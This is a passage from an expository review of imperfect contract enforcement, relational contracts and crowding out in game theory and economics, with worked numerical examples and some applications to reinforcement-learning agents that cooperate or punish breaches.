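- defectors, who refuse contracts and always defect
- fake committers, who accept contracts and defect anyway
- free riders, who cooperate under a contract that someone else has paid for, but never propose one and otherwise defect

Han and colleagues worked out when a single proposer is more likely to take over a population of defectors, fake committers or free riders than one of those players is to take over a population of proposers. The set-up cost has to be less than two thirds of what each player gains from mutual cooperation, or 0.67 in this game. The compensation θ also has to satisfy θ > g + 0.75ε, which follows from the model's payoffs. It has to exceed the temptation because a proposer needs to earn more than the fake committers around it, who pay no set-up cost.

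If a fake committer sometimes gets away with it, Han and colleagues replace the compensation with its expected value, pθ. Under the contract with θ = 1.5, this gives the following minimum enforcement probabilities:

| Set-up cost ε | Required p if the proposer pays | Required p if both pay half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 1 | contracts do not spread | 0.83 |
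| 1.5 | contracts do not spread | 0.92 |

A set-up cost does not affect whether a rational signatory complies, but it raises the standard the enforcer must meet when the population learns by imitation.

In simulations with 100 players and a compensation of 4, proposers made up the whole population most of the time when the set-up cost was low. Raising the compensation beyond a certain point barely helped. Han and colleagues also simulated players who punish defectors at their own expense without a prior contract. When the cost was equally small, these punishers had to impose a penalty of about 14 to achieve as much cooperation. When the cost was large, punishment worked better than contracts because it also penalized the free riders.

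Reputation can replace compensation. In the model in *Words are not Wind* (2023), commitments are public and affect a player's reputation. High levels of cooperation evolved wherever its benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment.

### Who pays for the contract?

The set-up cost has a limit of 0.67 because of the free riders. When a free rider meets a proposer, both cooperate, but only the proposer pays. If the cost is too high, free riders displace the proposers, and once nobody proposes contracts, everyone defects.

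Han and colleagues solve this by having proposers ask for half the set-up cost and refuse to play with anyone who won't pay it. The limit then triples to 2, the entire cooperative gain. The compensation can also be lower, since it only has to exceed g + 0.25ε. This works because the proposer can exclude those who refuse to share the cost.

Free riders do less damage than this suggests if they can coexist with proposers. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, allowed for mixed populations and found that the two types often settle into a stable balance. With the payoffs used here and ε = 0.25, their formula gives 86% proposers and 14% free riders when proposers pay only after the other player has agreed. About 2% of pairs then consist of two free riders, and only these pairs fail to cooperate.

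If proposers have to pay before they know whether the other player will accept, as with a lawyer who drafts the contract in advance, free riders can be necessary to stop defectors from taking over. A proposer in a population of defectors loses the set-up cost in every encounter, so defection is stable. Defectors took over when the researchers removed free riders from the model, but proposers and free riders together kept them out. The payoffs suggest that this is because free riders can become common by chance. A free rider among defectors does exactly as well as they do, because nobody offers it a contract. A proposer that appears later then finds partners willing to accept its contract.

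In repeated games, free riders lost this useful role and mostly reduced cooperation. The set-up cost mattered less, as *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* also found, because one payment covered several rounds.

The problem recurs in larger groups when somebody has to call in the enforcer. In the public goods game of Christoffersen and colleagues, an agent that invests nothing pays up to 1.2, which the contract distributes among the others. Suppose that calling in the enforcer costs 0.3. In a group of four, each of the other three would receive 0.4, so any of them would pay for enforcement if nobody else did, but each would rather leave it to someone else. In a group of eight, each would receive only 0.17, so nobody would pay, although together they would gain 0.9 after covering the cost. The contract could restore the threat by using part of the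 penalty to reimburse whoever calls in the enforcer.

### Institutions that pay people to sign or comply

An institution with its own budget can pay for enforcement so that the parties don't have to. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2022) compared ways to spend such a budget. If the budget was large enough, rewarding players who kept their commitments promoted cooperation better than punishing those who broke them. Under either policy, using part of the budget to reward players for joining a commitment increased cooperation further. This last result fits the finding by Hughes and colleagues that their agents learned to avoid penalties by never signing.

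The institution has to be careful about what it rewards. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players leave the game after committing. The payoffs are the same as in Han and colleagues' example, except that if either player leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Without rewards, the option to leave made players more willing to commit, but when commitments had even a small cost, almost nobody cooperated and many players left.

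Song and Han then tested two rules for how the institution gives rewards. The strict rule rewarded only committed players who cooperated. A reward of about 0.75, somewhat less than the temptation, was enough to turn a population of mostly defectors into one of mostly cooperators. The flexible rule rewarded any committed player who did not defect, so some players committed, left the game and collected the reward. The strict rule was better for cooperation, but the flexible rule could give players a higher total payoff when leaving had a high payoff and the budget was small.

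Song and Han leave the rewards out of their measure of welfare because the institution pays what the players receive, but somebody has to provide the money. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reward of 1 for each complying agent would offset the temptation to defect, but it would take 2 per contract, as much as the agents gain by cooperating. If the agents funded the rewards themselves by each paying in 1 beforehand, they would be making a deposit that they get back by complying, and losing it would be a penalty for defecting.

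The cost of enforcement also depends on how many agents already cooperate. *First carrot, then stick* points out that rewarding many cooperators or penalising many defectors is either very costly or, on a limited budget, ineffective. Rewards therefore cost least when cooperation is rare, and more as it spreads. An institution that relies on penalties pays the most at the start, when most agents still breach and it has not yet collected anything.

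## Can repeated dealing make up for weak enforcement?

An agent that will meet the same partner again has something to lose from a breach even if no enforcer catches the breach. Many businesses rely on this. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, describes Macaulay's finding in the 1960s that American firms often traded under loosely specified contracts. A buyer's order form and the supplier's acknowledgement would carry different terms on the back, and nobody tried to reconcile them. The firms had a relational contract, in that they did so much business together that they expected to settle any dispute themselves.

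### The future against the temptation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma round after round without an enforcer, and each will defect for good once the other has defected. Let δ be the discount factor from one round to the next. (If the dealings might end at any time, δ also includes the chance that there is a next round.) Defecting gains an agent 1 immediately. In every later round it earns −2 instead of −1, a loss of 1 per round, and these losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). The agent cooperates if this total is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 0.5. The threat is credible because an agent whose partner defects does best to defect too.

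The economic theory grew out of work on employment. In *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (2023), MacLeod and Malcomson revisit a theorem they proved in 1989. Courts cannot verify the quality of a worker's output, so a legal contract can fix a wage but cannot tie pay to quality. The employer can still promise a bonus that it is free to withhold, an arrangement Bull analysed in 1987. If the two dealt only once, the employer would withhold the bonus, and the worker, expecting this, would make no effort. In a continuing relationship, the agreement can hold if their combined discounted future gains are at least as large as the worker's cost of effort and each prefers staying to leaving.

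Only the sum of the gains matters, because payments can shift them towards whichever party is more tempted. Suppose two agents have temptations of 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 each. Mutual defection gives the more tempted agent −1.5, so it gains only 0.5 per round from cooperation and complies only if δ is at least 0.75. Its partner gains 1.5 per round and complies if δ is at least 0.25. If the partner pays it 0.5 after every round in which both cooperated, both comply at δ = 0.5. The payment needs no enforcer either, since withholding it would save the partner 0.5 but forfeit future gains worth 1.

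### Adding a weak enforcer

With an enforcer that catches a breach with probability p, the immediate gain from breaching falls from 1 to 1 − pθ. The future losses stay the same, so an agent complies if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − pθ, or δ ≥ (1 − pθ)/(2 − pθ).

An enforcer with θ = 1.5 and p = 0.4 achieves nothing in a single round, but in a repeated game it lowers the required δ from 0.5 to 0.29. Every increase in p lowers the patience that cooperation requires.

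This assumes that the partner notices every breach. In the prisoner's dilemma it can detect a breach from its own reward, but in a noisier environment it might learn of one only when the enforcer catches it. Then an undetected breach has no consequences, and the condition becomes p(θ + δ/(1 − δ)) ≥ 1. Malcomson derives a similar result for a buyer who checks quality with some probability. The future gains must be at least the supplier's cost of quality divided by that probability, so halving the probability doubles the gains needed.

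| p, with θ = 1.5 | Required δ if the partner notices every breach | Required δ if it learns of breaches only from the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | no δ is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both columns also assume a fallback of −2. If an agent could earn −1.5 per round after a breach, perhaps by trading with someone less suitable, it would have only half as much to lose. The required δ would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 without an enforcer, and from 0.29 to 0.44 with p = 0.4 and a partner that notices every breach. An agent that could replace its partner at once with an equally good one would have nothing to lose. In MacLeod and Malcomson's labour market, unemployment can provide the missing deterrent, because a dismissed worker cannot simply walk into another job. (Better enforcement can itself improve the fallback and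 so weaken a relational contract.)

### Punishments that end

Permanent defection is a harsh response to a breach that may have been a mistake. If the agents return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, an agent that breaches loses only δ in future payoff, and deterrence requires δ ≥ 1 − pθ. At δ = 0.5, agents without an enforcer have to punish a breach with permanent defection. With weak enforcement at p = 0.4, the remaining temptation to breach is only 0.4, so one round of punishment is enough and the agents can return to cooperation sooner.

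The threat to stop cooperating also deters nobody if both agents expect to forgive a breach, and both would gain by doing so. MacLeod and Malcomson credit van Damme (1989) with a solution for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation resumes on terms that give all the future gains to the injured party. In the running example with δ = 0.5 and no enforcer, the agent that breached could pay its partner 2 before the next round. That payment equals everything the agent stands to gain from renewed cooperation, so it loses as much as it would from a permanent break, yet the pair together loses nothing. With p = 0.4, a payment of 0.8 would be enough. This solution suits risk-neutral parties but may fail if one is risk-averse.

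Mistakes are also likely when the parties see only a noisy result of each other's efforts. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that the best agreement then often repeats the same terms every round and needs only two levels of pay. The worker receives the full bonus if the result passes a cut-off and none otherwise. The value of the relationship limits the bonus the employer can credibly promise, so the employer does best to pay all of it for the results that most strongly indicate effort. If instead only the worker knows the cost of effort in each round, the best agreement may demand the same inefficiently low effort whatever the cost.

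### Paying for a clearer contract

The parties may be able to raise p by spending more on the contract, as in Kvaløy and Olsen's model. A clearer contract makes the court less likely to err.

More patient agents need less enforcement. Suppose an enforcement probability of p reduces each agent's payoff by 0.3p in every round of the prisoner's dilemma. With θ = 1.5, agents that meet only once need p = 0.67, which takes 0.2 from the 1 that each gains by cooperating. Agents that meet repeatedly need p = 0.42 at δ = 0.3, which takes 0.125 per round, and they need no enforcer at δ = 0.5.

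At δ = 0.3, a free enforcer would have to catch only 38% of breaches. If the agents have to pay for the enforcer, it must catch slightly more, because the expense makes future cooperation less valuable and the threat of losing it a weaker deterrent.

### Capped penalties and an unfamiliar partner

Raising the penalty θ may be impossible, since courts often strike down agreed damages that look like punishment rather than compensation. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, study how a buyer and a seller should trade when the law caps the penalty for breach but the injured party can also end the relationship. They note that their penalties can be read as expected penalties, which correspond to pθ here and account for the chance that courts fail to enforce the law.

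If both parties know the seller's costs, they can trade as long as the discounted value of future trade, plus the two parties' penalties, covers the cost of producing the current delivery. Again, only the sum of the penalties matters, because the buyer can pay more of the price before delivery and less after. This reduces the buyer's temptation to withhold payment and increases the seller's temptation to withhold the goods.

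A seller with private knowledge of its costs is harder to deal with. Suppose a low-cost seller can produce for 2 per unit and should ideally deliver 10 units, while a high-cost seller produces for 3 per unit and should deliver 6 units for 18. The low-cost seller could pose as a high-cost one and make a profit of 6, so the buyer has to offer it at least that much profit, which means paying at least 26 for the 10 units. A high-cost seller that delivered 10 units for 26 would lose 4. But if the buyer pays in advance, the high-cost seller can accept the low-cost contract, keep the 26, deliver nothing and pay the capped penalty. Martimort and colleagues call this a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy.

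The proposed solution is to start with small volumes and delay payments. A high-cost seller that planned to take the money and leave would then have to deliver at a loss for some time before it had received enough to make leaving worthwhile. As this plan becomes less attractive, volumes grow and eventually level off. The low-cost seller reaches the efficient volume, but the high-cost seller stays permanently below the volume it would have had under perfect enforcement, and weaker enforcement increases the shortfall. Critics of the original Channel Tunnel arrangements complained that contractors received too much of the money early on.

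The model assumes the parties can bind themselves to a long-term plan of volumes and prices, though either may breach it in any round. A purely relational contract could not achieve the same result.

### Learning algorithms that punish

In all these models the parties work out the consequences of a breach in advance. Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead considers owners who each deploy a learning agent in an environment that nobody yet knows. The owners choose learning algorithms rather than actions. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither owner could do better by deploying a different algorithm.

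Clifton and Riché construct such a pair of learning algorithms for perfect monitoring, where each agent can verify whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm. The algorithm divides time into blocks. In a normal block, the agent learns and then follows the policy that maximises an agreed measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of both rewards. If its counterpart deviated in the previous block, the agent instead learns and follows a policy that keeps the counterpart's reward low, then returns to cooperation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these algorithms are in equilibrium and converge to a policy that is at least locally optimal for welfare.

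One of the theorem's assumptions is ergodicity, which roughly means that no early mistake has permanent consequences. The paper describes this assumption as unrealistic. It also measures success by long-run average reward, which a gain from a single breach does not affect. This corresponds to δ approaching 1, so the theorem does not show how patient real learners would need to be.

#### Inferring a breach from behaviour

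Under imperfect monitoring, an agent has to infer from its counterpart's actions whether the counterpart is cooperating. Clifton and Riché built L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat") for this case, naming it after the strategy of copying a partner's last move. An L-TFT agent trains one network to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards and another to minimise its counterpart's reward. It also keeps one model of what the counterpart would do if it were learning cooperatively, and another fitted to the counterpart's observed actions.

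The agent draws 50 random samples from the counterpart's recent actions and compares how well the two models explain each sample. It punishes only if the fitted model does better in roughly 95% of them. This demanding standard of evidence reduces wrongful punishment but lets some breaches pass.

L-TFT was tested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same average payoffs as the running example, and in a version of the Coin Game where an agent loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of its colour.

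| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| L-TFT with L-TFT | mutual cooperation | each agent takes only its own coins |
| L-TFT with an ordinary learner | mutual defection | the ordinary learner does worse than L-TFT agents do together, and L-TFT earns very little |
| Two ordinary learners | not reported | no lasting mutual cooperation |

L-TFT could thus distinguish a copy of itself from a selfish learner, but the selfish learner did not learn to cooperate when punished. In the prisoner's dilemma, L-TFT punished for one episode at a time, which gives a learner little incentive to cooperate. If a learner defects unnoticed for an episode, it earns 0 per round, and a punishment of equal length then holds it to −2. Its average is −1, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

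The method also depended on careful setup. In the main tests, each agent knew its counterpart's learning rate. A later prisoner's dilemma test dropped this assumption, but the paper reports that good results took a fair amount of tuning. In the Coin Game, several routes to a coin can be equally good, and an agent that expected one route could mistake another for defection. Training the agents to keep their behaviour varied avoided this. Two firms that tuned their agents separately could not count on the agents being compatible in these ways.

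The tests did not include an agent designed to exploit L-TFT, for example by defecting just rarely enough to escape detection. They also had no outside enforcer. No published experiment appears to combine unreliable contract penalties with punishment by the partner, so the thresholds in the table above have not been tested on learning agents.

### Finding cooperation in the first place

L-TFT agents cooperate because their designers train them on the sum of both rewards. Agents that learn only from their own reward have to discover that cooperating earns them more, and early in training it does not. If an agent's partner acts at random, defecting now does not affect what the partner does in the next round, so the agent gains 1 and loses nothing later. With p = 0.4 and θ = 1.5, the gain shrinks to 0.4, which should slow the drift towards defection but would not reverse it.

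Future dealings affect an agent's current choices only if the agent can observe and remember what its partner did, gives enough weight to later rewards, and has a partner that already responds to its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues supplied such a partner in the Gifting game, and the fixed neighbours in Zhao and colleagues' grid helped in a similar way.

Designers can also supply the missing response to defection. Clifton and Riché describe earlier work in which agents plan in advance and train a separate policy for punishing defection. In other work, learners can see the parameters of their partner's policy and take its learning into account. These learners cooperated more than ordinary learners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but an owner might still profit by deploying a different algorithm against them.

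People do not always play an equilibrium, even when they know what it is. MacLeod and Malcomson report experiments in which Brandts and MacLeod (1995) recommended strategies to people before they played. People followed the advice when it described a unique and stable equilibrium, but often departed from it in complicated games with several stages.

### Anonymous, copied and short-lived agents

An agent that can return under a new name avoids the future losses that are supposed to deter it from cheating. MacLeod and Malcomson describe a market, studied by Carmichael and MacLeod (1997), where strangers meet, talk, play a prisoner's dilemma and then decide whether to stay together. The most profitable plan in this market is to promise cooperation, cheat and leave for a new partner.

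An entry cost can deter agents from breaching and moving on to new partners. In Carmichael and MacLeod's model, new partners exchange gifts that cost the giver more than they benefit the recipient, which makes repeatedly starting over expensive. Suppose a breaching agent in the running example can always find another partner but must pay an entry cost each time. At δ = 0.9, a cost of 1.11 deters the breach without an enforcer, and a cost of 0.44 is enough with an enforcer at p = 0.4. The enforcer must be able to collect the penalty before the agent vanishes, for example from a deposit.

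If agents keep a stable identity, a whole community can punish a breach. *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (MacLeod, 2006) cites Greif's history of medieval long-distance trade. Maghribi merchants relied on their community to keep agents from running off with goods. Genoese merchants faced the same problem and instead paid agents so well that they would not risk losing the position.

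Because the agents are software, an operator could replace an excluded agent with a fresh copy, so excluding individual agents would deter little. Partners might respond by punishing all of the operator's copies for a breach by any one of them. Suppose three copies each deal with a different partner at δ = 0.3, without an enforcer, so that each relationship is worth 0.43 in future gains. A single breach would then gain 1 but lose 1.29 by ending all three relationships. But the operator could have all three copies breach at once, gaining 3 for the same loss, so collective punishment works only if the copies cannot coordinate their breaches.

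The risk of being shut down lowers an agent's effective δ. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 and a 40% chance of being shut down after each round has an effective δ of 0.48, which is just too low for cooperation without an enforcer. The agent would still comply if p were 0.4.

A known final round does more damage. In that round the agents have no future dealings to protect, so a contract with pθ below 1 cannot prevent a breach. Agents that foresee this have no future cooperation to protect in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With θ = 1.5, the enforcer would have to catch two thirds of breaches, as in a single round. Yet people often cooperate in games with a known end. Kreps and colleagues (1982) explained this by the chance that a partner always reciprocates, which makes it worth maintaining a reputation for cooperation until near the end.

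According to MacLeod and Malcomson, Crémer (1986) showed how people with finite careers can sustain cooperation in an organisation that may last indefinitely. A firm that deploys one short-lived agent after another could similarly have a lasting reputation to protect. That reputation could deter the agents from breaking contracts only if the firm included its own later losses from a breach in the rewards on which it trains them.

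## Can partial enforcement do worse than none, or better than perfect?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a better enforcer never reduces cooperation, because compliance requires only that pθ be at least g. It can reduce cooperation when the parties also rely on trust, trade in a wider market, or have good reasons to leave a contract.

### A better fallback

Formal enforcement can weaken a relational contract by improving the fallback, which is what the agents earn if cooperation ends. Suppose two agents each earn 1 per period by cooperating, a breach gains an agent 0.5 after any penalty, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. At this δ, losing an amount in every later period is as bad as losing it once today. With a fallback of 0, a breach gains 0.5 and loses 1, so both agents cooperate. If a court begins to enforce part of the agreement, and each agent could then earn 0.6 without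 trusting the other, a breach still gains 0.5 but loses only 0.4. Cooperation fails, and each agent earns 0.6 per period instead of 1.

The court may also reduce the temptation, but not necessarily by enough to preserve cooperation. If the temptation had been 0.8 before the court intervened, the agents would have cooperated then but still would not now. More patient agents can keep cooperating with a better fallback, and at δ = 0.8 they can do so as long as it is no higher than 0.875.

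The fallback problem cannot arise in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. An enforcer with pθ below 1 leaves the fallback at −2, and one with pθ above 1 secures full cooperation without trust. The problem arises only when an enforcer can secure part of an agreement, such as the quantity of some work but not its quality.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, study a firm and a worker in this position. The worker contributes either 1 or 0 to the firm, and effort is the probability of contributing 1. As in MacLeod and Malcomson's model, a court cannot verify the contribution, but it can verify an imperfect measure of performance. Effort raises this measure a lot on some days and barely at all on others, and the worker knows which kind of day it is and adjusts effort to suit. Sears relied on an imperfect measure when it paid mechanics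 according to the repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs.

The firm can offer two bonuses, an enforceable one for the measure and a voluntary one for the contribution. If the firm withholds the voluntary bonus, the worker never trusts it again but will still work for the enforceable bonus, if the firm can afford to offer one. The firm therefore pays the voluntary bonus only if withholding it would cost at least as much in future profit.

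Let v be the variance of the ratio of effort's effect on the measure to its effect on the contribution. A perfect measure has v = 0. Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with an effort cost of 3a² for effort a, an outside wage of 0.02 and a discount rate of 8% per period. Their equations then give the following results, with profits shown as percentages of the highest possible profit.

| Distortion v | Profit without trust (the fallback) | Largest voluntary bonus the worker can trust | Profit under the best contract |
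|---|---|---|---|
| No usable measure | 0% (the firm closes) | 0.69 | 88% |
| 3.17 | 0% | 0.74 | 93% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.56 | 83% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 0 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0 | 88% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A poor measure helps at first because it makes the relationship more profitable, and the firm still loses everything by breaking its word because it could not stay in business on the measure alone. Once the measure is good enough for the firm to fall back on, further improvement destroys trust faster than it replaces it. Profit drops to 37% and does not return to its original level until the measure is almost perfect. Baker and colleagues (1994) write in their abstract that effective explicit contracts can rule out even voluntary ones that would have achieved the best possible outcome. At a discount rate of 5%, for instance, trust alone yields the full profit, while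 a measure with v = 0.4 leaves the firm with 62%.

The damage depends on what happens after a breach. If the worker then refused to deal with the firm at all, the firm could keep 96% of the highest profit at v = 0.92 instead of 37%. But the worker and the firm could agree to go back to the enforceable bonus. Baker and colleagues do not model this renegotiation, although they note that a broken promise may in practice undermine later explicit contracts too.

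This mechanism does not depend on human feelings, so it could operate among reward-maximising learners that have already learned to keep an agreement for the sake of future dealings. Learners that have not learned this would lose nothing when the fallback improves, so partial enforcement would simply benefit them.

### Leaving out terms that a court could enforce

Parties sometimes decline enforcement that is free. Erkal, Wu and Roe (2014), in *Strategic Incomplete Contracts*, cite Scott's (2003) survey of litigated contracts, many of which omitted terms a court could easily have verified. To find out why, they had 170 Purdue University students trade as buyers and sellers.

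A seller chose a quality q from 1 to 15 at a cost of q²/2, and the good was worth 12q to the buyer. Together, the pair earned the most, 72 points, at a quality of 12, and earned 30 if they did not trade. In one treatment, a computer could enforce any quality. In the others, it could enforce only 1 or 5, much as a court might tell a defective product from a sound one but not a good one from an excellent one. The buyer could always choose an informal contract instead, requesting any quality and offering a bonus that the buyer was free to withhold. After each round, the same pair continued with a probability of 0.8 or 0.5, which acts as δ.

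| | Any quality enforceable, δ = 0.8 | Only 1 or 5 enforceable, δ = 0.8 | Only 1 or 5 enforceable, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts that used the computer's enforcement | 81% | 35% | 54% |
| Average quality under enforced contracts | 11.7 | 4.9 | about the same as under informal contracts |
| Average quality under informal contracts | 7.1 | 7.0 | about the same as under enforced contracts |
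| Informal trades with the lowest quality | not reported | 15% | 34.5% |

When the pair was likely to meet again, most buyers gave up a guaranteed quality of 5 to try for higher quality, and on average they got it. When the relationship was likely to end soon, a third of informal trades produced the worst possible quality. After adjusting for other factors, Erkal and colleagues found that enforced contracts delivered quality about 1.4 to 2 points higher than informal trades in this case.

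Sellers judged promises quite well. They were more likely to reject a contract if the promised bonus was so large that the buyer would gain by withholding it, and buyers did withhold such bonuses more often. If the bonus was too small to cover the cost of good work, sellers tended to deliver less than they had agreed.

An enforced contract in the main experiment fixed the quality exactly, so a seller with a contract for quality 5 could not deliver more in return for a bonus. The main conclusions did not change in additional sessions where the contract prevented only lower quality, so this restriction probably doesn't explain why buyers avoided it.

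The experiment had no treatment without enforcement, so it cannot show whether partial enforcement was worse than none. The theory predicts that it should have been at δ = 0.5. According to the formula in the paper, an informal agreement on quality Q can hold only if

δ ≥ (c(Q) − c(1)) / (r(Q) − c(1) − F),

where c(Q) is the seller's cost, r(Q) is the value to the buyer and F is what the pair would earn together after a breach. Without enforcement, F is 30, and the pair could sustain a quality of 8, worth 64 points to them together. With a quality of 5 enforceable, F rises to 47.5. No informal agreement better than the enforced one can then hold at δ = 0.5, so the pair should settle for 47.5 points. At δ = 0.8, a quality of 12 is sustainable in both cases.

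The students fell short of these predictions. Nearly half the contracts at δ = 0.5 were informal, although in theory none should have been, and at δ = 0.8 informal quality was well below 12. People who achieve so little of what trust could theoretically deliver have less to lose from a better fallback. Even so, Erkal and colleagues report that Sloof and Sonnemans (2011), using a different experimental design, also found that weaker explicit incentives can support stronger relational contracts.

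### Compensation and carelessness

A court that compensates victims can also make people less careful about whom they deal with. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) models a first mover who decides whether to offer a contract and a second mover who then performs or breaches. In the paper's experiment, both get 0 if there is no contract and 1 if the second mover performs. After a breach, a court holds the second mover liable with probability p. If it does, the first mover still gets 1 and the second mover gets 0.7, because the loser pays the legal costs. Otherwise, the first mover gets −0.3 and the second mover gets 2.

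Some second movers care only about money, and they breach if p is below 0.77. Others dislike breaking a promise so much that they always perform. First movers can tell the two types apart. Whichever type earns more becomes more common over time.

- If p is below 0.23, a first mover would lose by dealing with someone who will breach, so only honest people get contracts. Honesty spreads until everyone performs.
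- If p is between 0.23 and 0.77, compensation is frequent enough that first movers offer contracts to anyone. At p = 0.5, a second mover averages 1.35 by breaching and gets 1 by performing. Honesty dies out, and eventually everyone breaches.
- If p is above 0.77, everyone performs, and neither type has an advantage.

Economists call the loss of honesty in the middle range crowding out. The first movers' judgement need not be perfect, as long as honest people get contracts noticeably more often than others when enforcement is weak. (In these payoffs, universal breach still leaves each pair with 1.7 out of a possible 2, because a breach mostly moves money from one party to the other.)

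In the experiment, 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard played nine rounds. The enforcement probability was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 0.1 for everyone in the last six rounds. In the five of six sessions that matched participants with random strangers, the share of contracts that second movers performed rose from 41% in round 4 to 77% in round 9. Second movers were also more likely to perform if their group had spent more rounds under low enforcement and fewer under medium enforcement, as the model predicts.

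But the claim in the title is about order, and ranking by participants' earnings gives a different result. These earnings can be calculated from the contract counts that Bohnet and colleagues report for the sessions with random matching.

| Enforcement probability | Rounds | First movers who offered a contract | Contracts performed | Average earnings per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1–3 | 100% | 86% | $2.96 |
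| 0.5 | 1–3 | 93% | 32% | $2.67 |
| 0.1 | 4–9 | 51% | 63% | $1.96 |

Under weak enforcement, half the first movers offered nothing, and a pair without a contract earned only $1. Medium enforcement produced twice as many breaches per contract but much more trade, and as long as everyone traded, it could never yield much less than $2.70. Weak enforcement did not overtake it in six rounds, but might have in a longer experiment if honesty had spread further.

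It is also unclear why performance improved. Participants knew how many contracts the group had performed but not whom they were facing, so first movers could not pick out honest partners as they do in the model. Second movers may have performed to keep the group's trust, but that would not explain why performance was highest in the last round, when they no longer had a reason to keep it. In the session with fixed pairs, by contrast, every second mover performed in round 8 and nobody offered a contract in round 9. *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a belief in other people's trustworthiness and treats it as working together with enforcement instead of replacing it.

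Crowding out depends on people's dislike of breaking promises. A learner that maximises reward lacks this motive unless its designers build it into the reward. In a population of pure reward maximisers, each pair earns 0 in this game at low p, 1.7 at p = 0.5 and 2 at high p, so more enforcement never lowers earnings. Selection could still act through designers' choices. If firms copied whichever agents earned most, and agents could recognise partners trained never to breach, weak enforcement would favour honest designs and medium enforcement opportunistic ones.

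### Buyers who want a way out

So far each contract has concerned only the parties to it. Anderson and Young (2002), in *Imperfect Contract Enforcement*, add a market where people can trade after a contract has failed. Buyers and sellers agree on a price before they pay the costs of travelling to a trading zone. Each buyer then learns the good's resale value at home and may refuse to honour the contract if that value has fallen. A court enforces only a fraction p of the contracts that buyers refuse to honour. If the court does not enforce a contract, the buyer and seller both go to a spot market, where traders meet at random and bargain.

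In the case Anderson and Young examine most closely, there are more buyers than sellers on the spot market, so some buyers cannot buy. Better enforcement raises the price sellers expect and attracts more of them, which helps buyers. But it also makes it harder for a buyer to escape a contract that turns out badly. If few extra sellers come, the second effect is larger and buyers are worse off.

For example, suppose resale values are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.9, sellers get the good for free, and spot bargaining gives them a fifth of the gain. Entry costs vary so that, at an expected price P, the quantity supplied is P and the quantity demanded is 0.9(1 − P). With these values, the model gives the following total gains after entry costs.

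| Broken contracts that the court enforces | Contracts carried out | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.201 |
| 49% | 70% | 0.130 | 0.089 | 0.218 |
| 81% | 90% | 0.127 | 0.104 | 0.231 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.237 |

Buyers do best when the court enforces about half of the broken contracts. Any small step away from perfect enforcement would make them better off, although perfect enforcement is still far better for them than none. Sellers gain from every improvement in enforcement, and so do the two sides combined. Imperfect enforcement is best only for the side with too many traders. In this example that side is the buyers, who gain 4% while the sellers lose 21%.

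The general condition depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%. Let B be the average resale value, P the price under perfect enforcement, S the average spot price, and L how far the below-average resale values fall short of B on average. Perfect enforcement is a local minimum for buyers if the elasticity is less than

P/(B − P) × (B − S)/(B − S − L).

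In the example, the elasticity is 1 and the right-hand side is about 2.1. A wider spread of resale values increases L and makes the chance to leave more valuable to a buyer. When supply hardly responds to price, even a small increase in enforcement from zero can hurt buyers. Anderson and Young suggest that this may be why traders in some poorer countries resist stricter courts, but they do not test it.

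Better enforcement can also harm everyone in the model. Buyers pay extra for a contract they expect to escape easily, and the higher price then gives more of them a reason to escape. An expectation that many contracts will fail can therefore be self-fulfilling. If many buyers have resale values bunched well above the average, the same court can lead to either a high or a low rate of performance. A slightly stricter court might then coincide with a jump from the high rate to the low one, though the model does not determine when this would happen.

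All of this requires a spot market open to the victims of a breach. Anderson and Young show that if an abandoned seller can only leave without a sale, every trader gains from better enforcement. If the seller can only renegotiate with the buyer who broke the contract, the number of trades is already efficient, and better enforcement only changes who gets what. This mechanism therefore can't harm two learning agents with no other partners. It could arise in a market of many reward-maximising agents, since the traders in the model care only about expected profit, but the agents would first have to learn what the spot market offers them.

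### Breaches worth allowing

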